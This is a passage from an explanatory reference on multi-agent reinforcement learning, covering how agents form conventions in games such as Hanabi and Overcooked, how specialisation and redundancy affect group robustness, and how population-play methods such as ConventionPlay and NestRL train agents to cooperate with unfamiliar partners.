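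Agents that used no conventions did no better with outsiders. Level 1 scored lowest of all levels with each of the three bots, including 10.83 with Rank Bot. An agent that reads hints literally will miss instructions its partner expects it to follow. So M in the formula is an idealisation too, and a grounded strategy may lose nearly half its usual score with a partner who relies on conventions.

In Cat and Dog, however, separate training runs began to produce different policies at higher levels, although in theory they should agree. Hu and colleagues explain that some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them accurately, and that each level amplified the errors of the one before. They suggest making the policies more random as a remedy.

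Even with perfect training, strangers could not earn 10 points in that game. If they are equally likely to use either code, the light carries no information, and the best they can do is earn 5 points by removing the barrier. Agents in that game therefore have to give up some efficiency to work with strangers. The two games differ in whether independent learners can reason their way to the same convention. In Hanabi, a useful hint usually concerns the card it touches, which gives later levels something to build on, but the other game has no such starting point because a light bulb has no natural connection to a cat.

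### How much do Hanabi players rely on conventions?

A group that gives up its conventions can lose at most what those conventions contributed. One guide to that contribution is the *convention gap*, which is how much less often plays fail than expected from the literal content of the hints alone.

*The Convention Gap* measured agents trained with off-belief learning. Their gap rose from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5, a level the 2021 paper did not report. In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal found a gap of 26.16 points for people, based on 425 games from an online Hanabi site. A positive gap doesn't prove that players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a positive gap.

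One rule accounts for three-quarters of the gap at level 5. When a partner gives a colour hint about a card, the agent often plays that card at once, although it may not know the number. Judged by the literal meaning of the hints alone, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail only 0.8%. They make up 40.4% of all plays at level 5, up from 18.1% at level 1.

People use this rule too, along with one that the agents hardly ever use, in which a player can hint at one card to get the partner to play a different card that no hint has touched. When people played such a card straight after a colour hint, the literal failure rate was 69.6% and the actual failure rate was 5.7%. The site's community teaches this move to its members, so these figures describe players who have learned a common system, and a casual player might well misread the hint.

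Players who rely more on conventions don't necessarily score higher. The people in the sample had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged 18.52 points, compared with Level 5's 24.16. The gap also doesn't show how much a newcomer would lower the team's score, because it measures only how far successful play depends on more than the literal hints.

Fukushima and Puphal's blocking experiment gives a better idea of how much the conventions helped. Using the same 1,000 decks each time, they blocked the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap at level 5. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points per game, but the drops from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. The largest of these drops was 0.39 points, and most of it came from general disruption, since blocking random plays just as often lowered the score by 0.27.

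When the researchers stopped the agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents tended to play it a turn later, and lost 2.03 points. Forbidding them to play any card known only by its colour lowered their score by 5.77 points.

This last figure is larger than the whole difference between level 5 and level 1, which is about 3 points. The level 1 agents had trained without conventions from the start, so they had learned other ways to score. The blocked agents had no chance to retrain, so Fukushima and Puphal describe the losses they measured as upper limits. For a group deciding whether to adopt a convention, the 3-point difference is the better guide to H − M.

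### Preparing for an unreliable partner

Agents can also prepare for strangers by allowing for the possibility that their partner will behave worse than expected. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained agents to avoid this kind of risk. If u is the return from an agent's choice, which depends on what its partner does, the agent tries to minimise

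(1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)]

where E is the average over the partner's possible actions. When τ is close to zero, the agent goes by the ordinary average. As τ grows, bad outcomes count for more, until only the worst one matters. (In the paper's experiments the scale runs the other way, and lower values mean more caution.)

In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters each get 4 if they both hunt stag, a hare is worth 2 whatever the other hunter does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The break-even formula gives a threshold of (4 − 2)/(4 − 0), so an agent that maximises its average payoff should hunt stag if it is more than 50% sure its partner will do the same. With τ = 1, an agent would need to be 88% sure.

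In a version of this game played on a grid, the less cautious agents learned to hunt stag, and their team returns in self-play approached 60. The most cautious learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. When the researchers made the partner behave erratically, the cautious agents kept a much larger share of their usual return. But comparing shares is misleading when the usual returns differ so much. A team that falls from 60 to 24 keeps only 40% of its return but would still earn more than one that stays at 20.

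In Overcooked, moderate risk aversion made agents more robust with almost no loss of efficiency. Self-play returns were fairly similar at all levels of risk aversion. When the partner took one fixed action, such as moving in the same direction, on 30% of steps, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return. Less risk-averse agents kept under 40%, as did agents from two methods without risk aversion.

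Whether caution helps with conventions is less clear. The erratic partner was familiar but kept making mistakes, which is a different problem from a stranger who competently follows another convention. Gonzales and colleagues also paired their agents with partners trained by a different method, and the moderately cautious agents earned about two to three times as much as those partners. But this compares members of the same team, so it doesn't show whether the team earned more than it would have with a less cautious agent.

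Caution can improve results even with familiar partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) proves this for some simple collaborative games and shows that caution can stop one agent from leaving all the work to the other. In one example, both players' returns rise as they become more cautious, then fall once they become too cautious to cooperate well.

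### Partners who want different things

Agents that share one reward have no reason to prefer one convention over another that works equally well. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that partners with conflicting interests face a separate trade-off. In one of their games, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

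Reasonable people could disagree about which outcome is fairer. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for the player who gets less. If the players could toss a coin that both can see, they would average 3 and 1.5, which gives the highest product of the two payoffs, another standard measure of fairness. So two designers could each build a fair-minded agent, and the agents could still choose different outcomes and get nothing.

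Stastny and colleagues tested this in a repeated version of the game and in a grid game where players collect coins. When two separately trained agents followed the same fairness principle, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and when they followed different principles, they did much worse. In the coin game, agents sometimes treated a partner's different fairness principle as cheating and punished it.

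The researchers then built agents that accept several principles and switch when they notice their partner following a different one. In the repeated game, these agents failed to coordinate only if they had no principle in common. But partners can exploit this flexibility. If the first player accepts either composer and the second insists on Stravinsky, they settle on Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got with Bach.

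Giving way is still the first player's best response, because insisting on Bach would earn nothing. But giving way rewards stubbornness, which gives designers a reason to build stubborn agents, and two stubborn agents with different preferences get nothing. Ben doesn't have this problem with Cleo, because if he fills the pots and lets her serve, they both get credit for the same soup.

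## What does specialisation do to groups of more than two?

When Cleo replaces Ana in a kitchen of two, half the team is new. In a kitchen of ten, nine cooks still share their habits, and one of them may be able to do Ana's job. But a larger kitchen may also divide the work into more roles, and production can stop if any role goes unfilled.

### Strangers in the minority and the majority

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for groups of two to sixteen agents. Researchers first train a group on a game, then place some of its members with unfamiliar agents that were trained separately and appear only in the tests. The score is the average return of the members from the original group.

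In one of the games, Pure Coordination, eight players collect items in three colours. When two players meet, they earn a reward if they have collected the same colour, and all three colours are equally good. The table shows the scores of agents trained with a method called OPRE, next to those of an agent that had practised on the test.

| Members of the trained group | Unfamiliar players | OPRE score | Score after practising on the test |
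|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | None | 4.5 | – |
| **7** | 1, who sticks to one colour | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| **4** | 4, with different favourite colours | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| **1** | 7, who all collect colour A | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| **1** | 7, who all collect colour B | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| **1** | 7, who all collect colour C | 1.0 | 3.2 |

With one visitor in the group, the other seven players scored 9% less than usual, and with four visitors, the other four scored 20% less. A lone visitor scored over three-quarters less than usual, although it could have more than tripled its score by collecting the same colour as everyone else. Agents trained with two other methods did slightly better as visitors, but still scored only 1.0 to 2.7.

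If players met at random and a stranger's colour matched a third of the time, the others would lose about 10% with one stranger, which is close to the small loss observed. With four strangers, they would lose about 38%, nearly twice the actual loss. The agents may have sought out players with matching colours, as the designers of the test hoped.

The seven strangers agree on a colour but the four do not, so the rows differ in more than the number of strangers. Leibo and colleagues also trained each method only once per game, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

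### Why Melting Pot penalises fixed roles

Melting Pot fills the seats in a test by drawing each player independently from the trained group, so the same agent can fill several seats while another fills none. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that this deliberately penalises groups with a fixed division of labour.

Specialisation can severely harm a group whose members are drawn at random, because some roles may go unfilled. Suppose five agents have each learned a different one of five roles. If five independent draws fill the seats, every role appears exactly once only 3.8% of the time (5!/5⁵). If eight agents have instead learned only two roles, four agents to each, eight independent draws include at least one agent for each role 99.2% of the time. These percentages are simple arithmetic and do not come from Leibo and colleagues, but they show why the researchers recommend redundancy where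 specialisation matters most. The researchers also recommend that agents choose their roles during play, in response to what the others are doing.

Their argument for this design concerns a manufacturer of self-driving cars. Its cars may be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the proportion may change from day to day, for example when a competitor issues a recall. The manufacturer cannot arrange for the right mix of specialists to meet at every junction.

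This argument works well for cars, but many groups control who works together. A restaurant manager can schedule one person who fills pots and one who serves for every shift. A test that often puts two servers together, with nobody to fill the pots, would exaggerate the risk of specialising for that restaurant.

### Do the scores show that specialists are fragile?

Leibo and colleagues also included a *universalisation test*, which fills every seat with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. The table compares results from this test, ordinary play and the tests that include unfamiliar agents, for two games in which players carry molecules around to keep chemical reactions going. Players must maintain two separate cycles of reactions in Metabolic Cycles and alternate between two reactions in Branched Chain Reaction. V-MPO is another training method.

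| Game and method | With training partners | With some unfamiliar agents | All copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metabolic Cycles, OPRE** | 237.9 | 138.6 to 177.6 | 1.5 |
| **Metabolic Cycles, V-MPO** | 185.6 | 96.0 to 148.2 | 6.9 |
| **Branched Chain Reaction, V-MPO** | 177.6 | 56.5 to 127.8 | 138.0 |

Leibo and colleagues infer from the score of 1.5 that some OPRE agents had specialised and relied on others to behave in a particular way. They conclude that such a division of labour can be efficient but makes the group less robust.

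The collapse suggests that the agents had specialised, but it is weak evidence about how well they cope when partners are replaced. An agent can fail with its own copies and still do well with other partners, as the scripts that only serve soup do. When OPRE agents played alongside unfamiliar agents, they kept 58% to 75% of their usual score. Part of that drop is probably because the tests were harder, since even an agent that had practised on them scored only 153.8 to 206.1.

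In Branched Chain Reaction, V-MPO agents kept 78% of their score when they played with copies of themselves (the universalisation test), but only 32% to 72% with unfamiliar agents. So a group can pass the universalisation test and still do badly with new partners.

A trade-off is clearer in another comparison, in which Leibo and colleagues trained each method with two kinds of reward, based on either an agent's own returns or the group's average. In an eight-player version of the Stag Hunt, OPRE agents trained with the group reward earned 41.6 with their training partners, compared with 29.5 for those trained with individual rewards. But when a lone agent visited a group of hare hunters, it earned only 2.4 if it had trained with the group reward, compared with 26.4 if it had trained with individual rewards. On these figures, agents trained with the group reward do better overall only if fewer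 than about a third of their games are visits to hare hunters.

Leibo and colleagues explain that agents with the group reward learned only to cooperate, so less cooperative players could take advantage of them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because these agents also did worse when visiting stag hunters (16.4 compared with 34.1). With A3C, a third training method, the group reward lowered the score even with familiar partners, so it brought no gain to offset the loss with new ones.

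### Assigned roles and helpful bystanders

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to over 50 games and 250 tests. It also let games assign roles, which can determine what a player can see and do. An agent trained for one role then plays only that role. This removes the penalty for a division of labour that is part of the game, but not for one that the agents work out among themselves.

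The scores in version 2.0 show another difficulty with testing groups, which is that a newcomer to a large group can score well because the other agents do the work. In one set of cooking tests, an agent that moved at random scored higher than any trained agent. The unfamiliar cooks were competent, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. One could detect this by comparing the group's output with its output when the newcomer's place is empty.

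Several kinds of game, including the cooking games, were too hard for all the trained agents, which scored close to random in the tests. Agapiou and colleagues used general-purpose methods without careful tuning, so these results are a poor guide to what newer agents could do.

### How much redundancy is worth paying for?

The value of redundancy depends on how likely members are to be missing and on what the spare members cost. Suppose a group has r roles, m members who can fill each role, and a probability p of losing any one member. If the losses are independent, the chance that every role still has someone to fill it is

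(1 − pᵐ)ʳ

With five roles, one member per role and a 10% chance of losing each member, the chance that every role stays filled is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Doubling the group to ten, with two members per role, raises this to 0.99⁵, or 95%.

An option that needs fewer people is to keep five specialists and add reserves who can each fill any role. The group can then fill every role as long as at least five people remain. The table compares these options using calculations made for this reference.

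| Group | Members | Chance that all roles are covered |
|---|---|---|
| **One specialist per role** | 5 | 59% |
| **Two specialists per role** | 10 | 95% |
| **One specialist per role, plus one flexible reserve** | 6 | 89% |
| **One specialist per role, plus two flexible reserves** | 7 | 97% |

Two flexible reserves give slightly better cover than five specialised ones. Suppose the group produces nothing unless all its roles are covered, and the reserves are idle when nobody is missing. Adding five specialised reserves is then worthwhile only if a day's full output is worth more than about 14 times the daily cost of one member, compared with about five times for two flexible reserves. Reserves cost less if they do useful work while waiting, but flexible reserves may cost more to train because they have to learn five jobs.

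The assumption that failures are independent matters too. If both holders of a role are copies of the same program, one fault may stop both, in which case the second adds no protection. If this were true of every role, the group of ten would be no safer than the group of five.

The calculation also covers only missing members. A newcomer who follows another convention can do more harm than a missing one, for example by taking plates to the wrong counter. A spare cook can fill the pots but can't stop the newcomer from getting in the way.

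### Replacing more than one member

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which several members may be strangers. A designer controls N members of a team of M, and the other M − N come from elsewhere. The problem reduces to ordinary ad hoc teamwork when N is 1 and to ordinary joint training when N equals M. The paper's example is a warehouse where it takes three robots to lift a box, and some of them come from another company.

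A small game shows why it isn't enough to design one good newcomer and copy it. Three agents each choose whether to take on a job (1) or not (0), and they win if exactly one of them takes it. A stranger takes it with probability ⅓.

One designed agent with two strangers wins 4/9 of the time, whatever it does. Two designed agents with one stranger also win at most 4/9 of the time if both follow the same random rule. But if one always takes the job and the other never does, they win whenever the stranger doesn't take it, which is 2/3 of the time. So a fixed division of labour among familiar members can help even when the team includes a stranger.

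This arithmetic extends to a team of three in which one member always takes the job and the other two never do. The team then loses members at random, and those who remain keep their roles.

| Members replaced by strangers | Wins with fixed roles | Wins if everyone chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 44% |
| **1** | 56% | 44% |
| **2** | 44% | 44% |

The fixed roles lose much of their benefit after one replacement, but on average they never do worse than random choice. The team wins 67% of the time if it loses a member who doesn't take the job, but only 33% if it loses the one who does. The remaining two could raise this to 67% by having one of them take over the job.

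### Mixed teams in larger games

Wang and colleagues also trained teams for a chase, in which at least two of three predators must catch the prey together, and for battles in the computer game StarCraft. They mixed members of teams that had trained with different methods, trying every number of outsiders from one to all but one of the team. The table shows the average returns for two of the methods, VDN and MAPPO. The maximum return in StarCraft is 20.

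| Task | Team size | VDN, own team | VDN, mixed teams | MAPPO, own team | MAPPO, mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predators and prey** | 3 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| **StarCraft, 3 against 5** | 3 | 9.9 | 11.0 | 16.9 | 11.6 |
| **StarCraft, 5 against 6** | 5 | 17.2 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| **StarCraft, 8 against 9** | 8 | 19.8 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| **StarCraft, 10 against 11** | 10 | 19.9 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

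In the last three battles, mixed teams kept a larger share of the return as the teams got bigger. With five members they kept 52% to 61%, and with ten they kept 86% to 91%. This may be because each member matters less in a larger team. But the larger battles were also more even, since six enemies outnumber five allies by 20%, while eleven outnumber ten by 10%.

The mixed VDN teams did slightly better than the original team in the battle of three against five, probably because the original team was weak and gained stronger members. The losses elsewhere may be larger than usual, because Wang and colleagues left out tasks where mixing teams made little difference.

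These averages do not show how the return changes with each extra replacement. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by adding increasing numbers of newcomers to established teams. They compared two kinds of newcomer, both of which learn to summarise and adjust to their teammates' behaviour. One had always trained as the only newcomer on its team, while the other had trained with varying numbers of fellow newcomers.

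Teams with a single newcomer did about equally well with either kind. As the number of newcomers grew, teams with the first kind did worse and fell behind teams with the second. In the battle of ten against eleven, newcomers of the first kind averaged 15.9 in mixed teams but only 12.2 in a team made up entirely of their own copies.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliar situations, because a team with many newcomers was unlike anything the first kind had trained for. The newcomers may also have lacked skills that their former teammates had always supplied.

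All the newcomers of one kind shared a single neural network, and Wang and colleagues warn that their method may do poorly when roles differ greatly. The experiment therefore shows how groups cope with several strangers, but not whether groups with highly specialised roles cope worse.

### Does diversity make a group more resilient?

Differences between members can also protect a group. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, proposed a measure of how differently the members of a team behave:

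SND = 2 Σ d(i, j) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of agents, the sum runs over every pair, and d(i, j) is the average distance between the actions that agents i and j would choose after the same observations. SND is therefore the average of this distance over all pairs.

SND compares what agents would do in the same situation, unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence used in the Overcooked experiments. If Ana and Ben both follow the rule "fill on the left, serve on the right", their SND is zero even while they do different jobs. This makes SND a better way to identify agents that cannot swap roles.

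A group can have a good deal of redundancy and still be diverse, because redundancy lowers SND only slightly when there are many roles. If five equally different specialists each gain an identical colleague, SND falls by 11%, while in the earlier calculation the chance of covering all five roles rises from 59% to 95%.

In one of Bettini and colleagues' experiments, two robots carried an unevenly loaded rod through a gap. Robots with separate policies and robots with a shared policy did equally well in normal conditions. When the researchers added errors to the robots' observations, those with separate policies lost less of their return.

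In another experiment, two robots had to travel together, and the triangular one could shield its round partner from the wind by moving in front. The wind blew for part of training, stopped, and later returned. Robots with separate policies learned the sheltered formation, kept it while the air was still, and earned the maximum reward as soon as the wind came back. Robots with a shared policy never learned the formation, because they could not observe which of them was triangular.

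This is evidence that different roles can help a team withstand a disturbance. But the comparison favoured separate policies because the robots weren't told their own shapes. With that information, a shared policy might have learned the same formation. Neither experiment tested replacing a robot, and if the triangular robot broke down, its partner would lose its shelter.

Bettini and colleagues caution that highly specialised agents cannot swap roles as conditions change, so a team without redundancy may suffer when one of them fails, but they did not test this. In their experiment with four agents steering a rowing boat, two on each side, the team did best when agents on the same side behaved identically and agents on opposite sides behaved in opposite ways. Forcing the agents to differ more than this, or to be too similar, lowered their reward.

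### Specialists who refuse other work

Having several members who could do a job doesn't help a group if they all refuse to do it. In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in a kitchen where agents had to organise themselves without a prior plan. Some agents refused any task outside their expertise. When all the agents did this, the kitchen completed significantly fewer meals. They also shared work less evenly, because an agent that only grilled would stand idle while others needed help.

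The agents formed clusters, working mostly with others who had the same speciality. The loss was smaller when the specialists actively approached others and preferred either starting new tasks or joining existing ones, which helped them find suitable work earlier.

Adding agents helped with onion soup because several could fetch and chop onions at once, although each extra agent helped less than the one before. Making steak required a fixed series of steps, so large teams had more agents than they needed. Panny and colleagues found that making communication more costly sped up steak production because it kept the teams small.

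The researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand, including the rule that made some refuse work. The simulation therefore shows what rigid specialists can do to a group, but not that learning agents would become so rigid. They also didn't replace any members, so the lost meals resulted from inflexibility within the original group.

### Do larger populations prevent private conventions?

Training with many different partners might stop agents from relying on the habits of a few. In *Quantifying the Effects of Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) found that enlarging a population or giving its members different motivations could make it more diverse, but that greater diversity improved performance in some cases and not others.

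Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) suggest one reason in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, which studied agents that learn to send and interpret messages. In a standard population, each receiver adapts to every sender it meets and can learn many private codes, so the senders have little need to agree on one. A stranger with a new code would still be hard to understand.

The researchers divided the population into pairs of one sender and one receiver, which limited how far receivers could adapt to other senders. Training also encouraged agents to align with the rest of the population. These agents tended to develop a shared language and could communicate with agents they had never met.

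## Can agents be trained to specialise and still adapt to new partners?

An agent that could tell which role a new partner had left open could keep the benefits of a fixed division of roles without depending on one partner. Enlarging the training population alone doesn't reliably produce such agents, so many researchers choose the training partners deliberately and have one agent practise with all of them.

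### Population play in two steps

The usual method works as follows:

1. Build a population of partners that play in different ways, and stop training them.
2. Train one agent with partners drawn at random from this population, without telling it which partner it has.

If the partners are b₁ to bₘ, the second step looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

[J(π, b₁) + … + J(π, bₘ)] / m

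The agent usually has a recurrent network, a neural network with a memory, so it can infer its partner's type from the game so far. For example, if half the partners are Red cooks and half are Blue, a good agent watches which job its partner starts and does the other one. It may still serve slightly fewer bowls than a cook who has only worked with Red cooks, because watching takes time.

Methods of population play differ mainly in how they build the population. PopGen, for example, generates partners as programs. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) introduced another method, L-BRDiv, which the table compares with three common baselines.

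| Method | Year | Training partners | What the population can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious Co-Play (FCP)** | 2021 | Policies from separate self-play runs, plus less-trained versions of them | Conventions that self-play rarely finds |
| **Maximum-entropy training (MEP)** | 2023 | Policies rewarded for varied behaviour | Partners that need a different response |
| **CoMeDi** | 2023 | Policies that do well with themselves and badly with each other | Conventions that partly work together |
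| **L-BRDiv** | 2023 | Partners that each need a different best response | Responses beyond a preset number |

FCP relies on random seeds to produce variety, but as Rahman and colleagues point out, seeds don't guarantee it. Sriraman and colleagues built a matching game with four equally good conventions, which covered six, two, one and one actions. Most self-play runs found the largest convention. The researchers then grouped the policies by convention and drew training partners from each group equally often. An agent trained this way earned up to 40% more with test partners spread evenly over the four conventions.

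MEP rewards variety directly, but partners can behave differently and still need the same response from an agent. One cook may walk clockwise to the pot and another anticlockwise, but both need a partner who serves. Rahman and colleagues raise this objection to a related method that rewards different sequences of states and actions.

CoMeDi is one of a family of methods that look for incompatible partners. Rahman and colleagues identify two risks in this approach. First, it can overlook a convention that works fairly well with one already in the population. For example, it might never find a Crimson cook, who serves 17 bowls with a Red partner and 18 with another Crimson cook. Second, it can produce saboteurs, because a policy scores better if it does badly with outsiders. A cook who tips out the soup whenever she is paired with an outsider would count as usefully different, but an agent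 would learn very little from practising with her.

L-BRDiv starts from the responses that the agent needs to learn, called the *minimum coverage set*. This set contains a best response to every possible partner, and removing any member would leave some partner without one. If every possible partner either always fills or always serves, the set has two members, "serve" and "fill". Training with a hundred partners who all fill, each in a slightly different way, would teach the agent only "serve".

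To approximate this set, L-BRDiv trains K pairs together, each with an agent aᵢ and a partner bᵢ. It maximises the total return of the pairs, subject to two conditions for every i and j that differ:

J(aⱼ, bᵢ) + τ ≤ J(aᵢ, bᵢ)

J(aᵢ, bⱼ) + τ ≤ J(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here τ is a small positive number. Each partner must do slightly better with its own agent than with any other agent, and each agent must do slightly better with its own partner than with any other partner. The Crimson cook would qualify if τ were below 1. Once a pair meets the margin, making the other pairings worse has no further benefit, so there is less reason to produce saboteurs. But the designer must choose K without knowing how many responses the task requires, and if K is too small, the population will miss some of them.

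### Why rigid partners produce followers

Methods such as FCP, MEP and CoMeDi mostly train agents with partners that keep to one convention whatever the agent does. Sriraman and colleagues argue that such partners act as leaders, so the agent becomes a follower. It accepts even a poor convention because it has never trained with a partner that would switch to a better one.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a partner keeps choosing an option worth v points a round, although another option is worth w. The agent can match the partner at once, or spend k rounds choosing the better option and earning nothing, to see whether the partner switches. If the game has T rounds and the chance that the partner will switch is p, trying is worthwhile when

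p > kv / [(T − k)(w − v)]

With invented values of v = 4, w = 10, T = 20 and k = 4, the agent should try if p is above 1/6, or about 17%. Because p is zero for a rigid partner, an agent that has met only rigid partners learns never to try.

An agent that follows its partner works well with a leader, but two followers can wait for each other indefinitely. This is a problem for an agent meant to work with people, because many of them will also be trying to fit in.

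### ConventionPlay: learning when to lead

Sriraman and colleagues designed ConventionPlay to produce agents that can both lead and follow. In the October 2026 version, it has four steps:

1. Train 30 or 40 rigid policies by self-play, using different random seeds.
2. Pair every policy with every other, record the returns in a cross-play matrix, and use the matrix to sort the policies into conventions.
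3. Train a set of followers. Each one practises with policies from at least two conventions, but never from all of them.
4. Train the final agent with a mixture of the rigid policies and the followers.

The researchers tried two ways of sorting the policies. *Spectral clustering* groups policies that earn similar returns with the same partners. Red and Crimson cooks would fall into one group, because both do well with Red cooks and badly with Blue ones. *Matrix factorisation* gives each policy i a weight z(i, s) for each convention s, and approximates the return of policies i and j as

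X(i, j) ≈ Σ z(i, s) w(s) z(j, s)

where the sum runs over the conventions and w(s) is the return when both policies follow convention s. The predicted return is high only if both policies have large weights for the same valuable convention. In either case, the researchers told the program how many conventions to look for, based on their knowledge of each game.

The gaps in the followers' knowledge are essential because they make the final agent test what its partner can do. If every follower could adopt any convention, the agent could start on the best one and expect its partner to join in. But some partners are rigid and others know only a few conventions, so the agent learns to try a valuable convention, watch the response, and then either lead or follow.

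Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three games:

- **Matching game.** This is the eight-action, 20-round game described earlier. Each player sees the other's last three actions.
- **Rendezvous.** Two players must meet at one of six landmarks. They can see each other's velocity but not each other's position.
- **Task-Relay.** Two players build an object by one of five routes, such as welding or riveting. Only the player holding the object can use a tool, and changing tools takes time, so one works while the other prepares the next tool.

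The table shows coordination efficiency, the share of the best possible return that an agent achieves with each partner, when every convention has a different value. SyKLRBR, from Cui and colleagues' work on Hanabi, trains each new level of agents with partners from all the levels below. The CoMeDi agent here has the same type of network as the others, and the ConventionPlay agent uses spectral clustering.

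| Method | Matching, rigid partners | Matching, followers | Rendezvous, rigid partners | Rendezvous, followers | Task-Relay, rigid partners | Task-Relay, followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FCP** | 95% | 39% | 87% | 75% | 53% | 18% |
| **SyKLRBR, five levels** | 93% | 42% | 88% | 74% | 61% | 4% |
| **MEP** | 56% | 64% | 56% | 60% | 8% | 2% |
| **CoMeDi** | 48% | 51% | 64% | 56% | 32% | 5% |
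| **ConventionPlay** | 86% | 81% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 67% |

ConventionPlay did best with followers in all three games. The older methods did worst in Task-Relay. Sriraman and colleagues describe agents in that game repeating non-committal actions while each waited for the other to choose a route.

Some of the gain must have come from settling on a convention faster, not just from finding a better one. In a version of the matching game where all conventions had the same value, ConventionPlay still earned 86% of the maximum return with followers, compared with 66% for FCP.

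However, the followers in this test came from much the same procedure as ConventionPlay's training partners. In a stricter test with hand-written followers, ConventionPlay's efficiency was 78% in Rendezvous and 68% in Task-Relay, still well ahead of FCP's 63% and 28%. In the matching game, the advantage almost disappeared (51% compared with 49%).

The table is less useful for ranking the older methods. FCP clearly beats CoMeDi with rigid partners in the table, but CoMeDi did better than FCP with the worst partner in Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked test. Sriraman and colleagues gave FCP 30 to 40 training partners in each game, but gave MEP and CoMeDi only 10 to 20. They did not test L-BRDiv.

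### NestRL: practising with partners that adapt

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, also train agents with partners that adapt. They cite a 2022 result by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. A designer therefore has to assume something about how partners adapt. NestRL assumes that they learned by adjusting to rigid partners, and builds its agents in levels:

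1. Write a rigid program for each recipe (level 0).
2. Train adaptive partners with these programs (level 1), then stop training them.
3. Train the final agent with the adaptive partners (level 2).

The final agent trains only with adaptive partners, whereas ConventionPlay uses a mix of adaptive and rigid partners. The test was a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Each cook can reach only some of the ingredients, and every dish needs one ingredient from each cook's side. Each partner stayed for a round of five episodes, and a pair succeeded in an episode if they delivered a dish before time ran out.

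When every partner could make all three recipes, six network designs succeeded 35% to 63% of the time after training with rigid partners alone, and 68% to 92% of the time after nested training. NestRL's own design improved from 63% to 82%. The comparison kept each design fixed, so the improvement must come from the training partners. The improvement was statistically significant for four of the six designs in tests that compared results partner by partner.

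In the recordings, Level 1 agents mostly waited, choosing a recipe after their rigid partner in 86% of episodes. Level 2 agents, which had trained with partners that wait, chose first in 80% of episodes. When they did, their partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time.

In a harder kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two. The agent now began by picking up one ingredient and holding it. Partners that could use the ingredient responded after a median of 12 steps, while the others took 29. The agent's first ingredient suited its partner in 87% of episodes, although only a third of the partners could use any given ingredient. One would expect about this rate if the agent guessed in the first episode of a round and remembered the answer in the other four, since (⅓ + 4)/5 is 87%.

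The agent rarely recovered from a wrong guess. It switched to a suitable ingredient in 61% of the episodes that began with one, and 21% of the episodes with a switch ended with a delivered dish. No episode succeeded without a switch, so the overall success rate after a wrong guess was only about 13%.

Biswas and colleagues also argue that nested training prevents private signals. The level 0 programs have none, and agents at each later level train with partners that no longer change, so the two cannot invent a code together. For comparison, agents that trained jointly succeeded every time with their own partners but only 19% of the time with others. Some pairs failed even when both had learned the same recipe.

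The proof, though, assumes that one policy can be a best response to every training partner. This is unlikely when the agent must spend time finding out which partner it has, as in the harder kitchen. The proof also assumes that the hand-written programs contain no private signals.

Most of these results come from artificial partners built in the same way as the training partners, but Biswas and colleagues also tested agents with 25 people. People paired with a NestRL agent delivered a dish in 80% of episodes, compared with 52% for those paired with PACE, one of the other designs. The NestRL pairs improved from one episode to the next, while the PACE pairs did not.

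### A language model with the same partners

Biswas and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-6.1, a language model they had not trained on it. The model read a description of the kitchen and a summary of earlier episodes with the same partner. It chose from skills such as picking up or chopping an ingredient, and a separate program handled the movement. The table shows success rates with adaptive partners. The last row gives the range for the five other designs, which were trained only with rigid partners.

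| Agent | Partners that can make every recipe | Partners that can make only some |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1** | 89% | 33% |
| **NestRL** | 82% | 77% |
| **Other designs** | 35–56% | 28–41% |

The language model succeeded every time with rigid partners, whose recipe was obvious from their actions. It also did well with partners that could follow any lead, because it only had to choose a recipe and start. But when it had to infer what its partner could make, it failed in two-thirds of episodes. It learned during each round, and its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth.

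These results show that knowing how to cook and take the lead is not enough to work out a stranger's limits quickly. This does not mean that language models are worse at this than trained agents in general, because NestRL had practised at length with partners of these types and GPT-6.1 had not. The other trained designs, which lacked that practice in the harder kitchen, did about as badly as GPT-6.1.

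### When do agents learn what their partners are good at?

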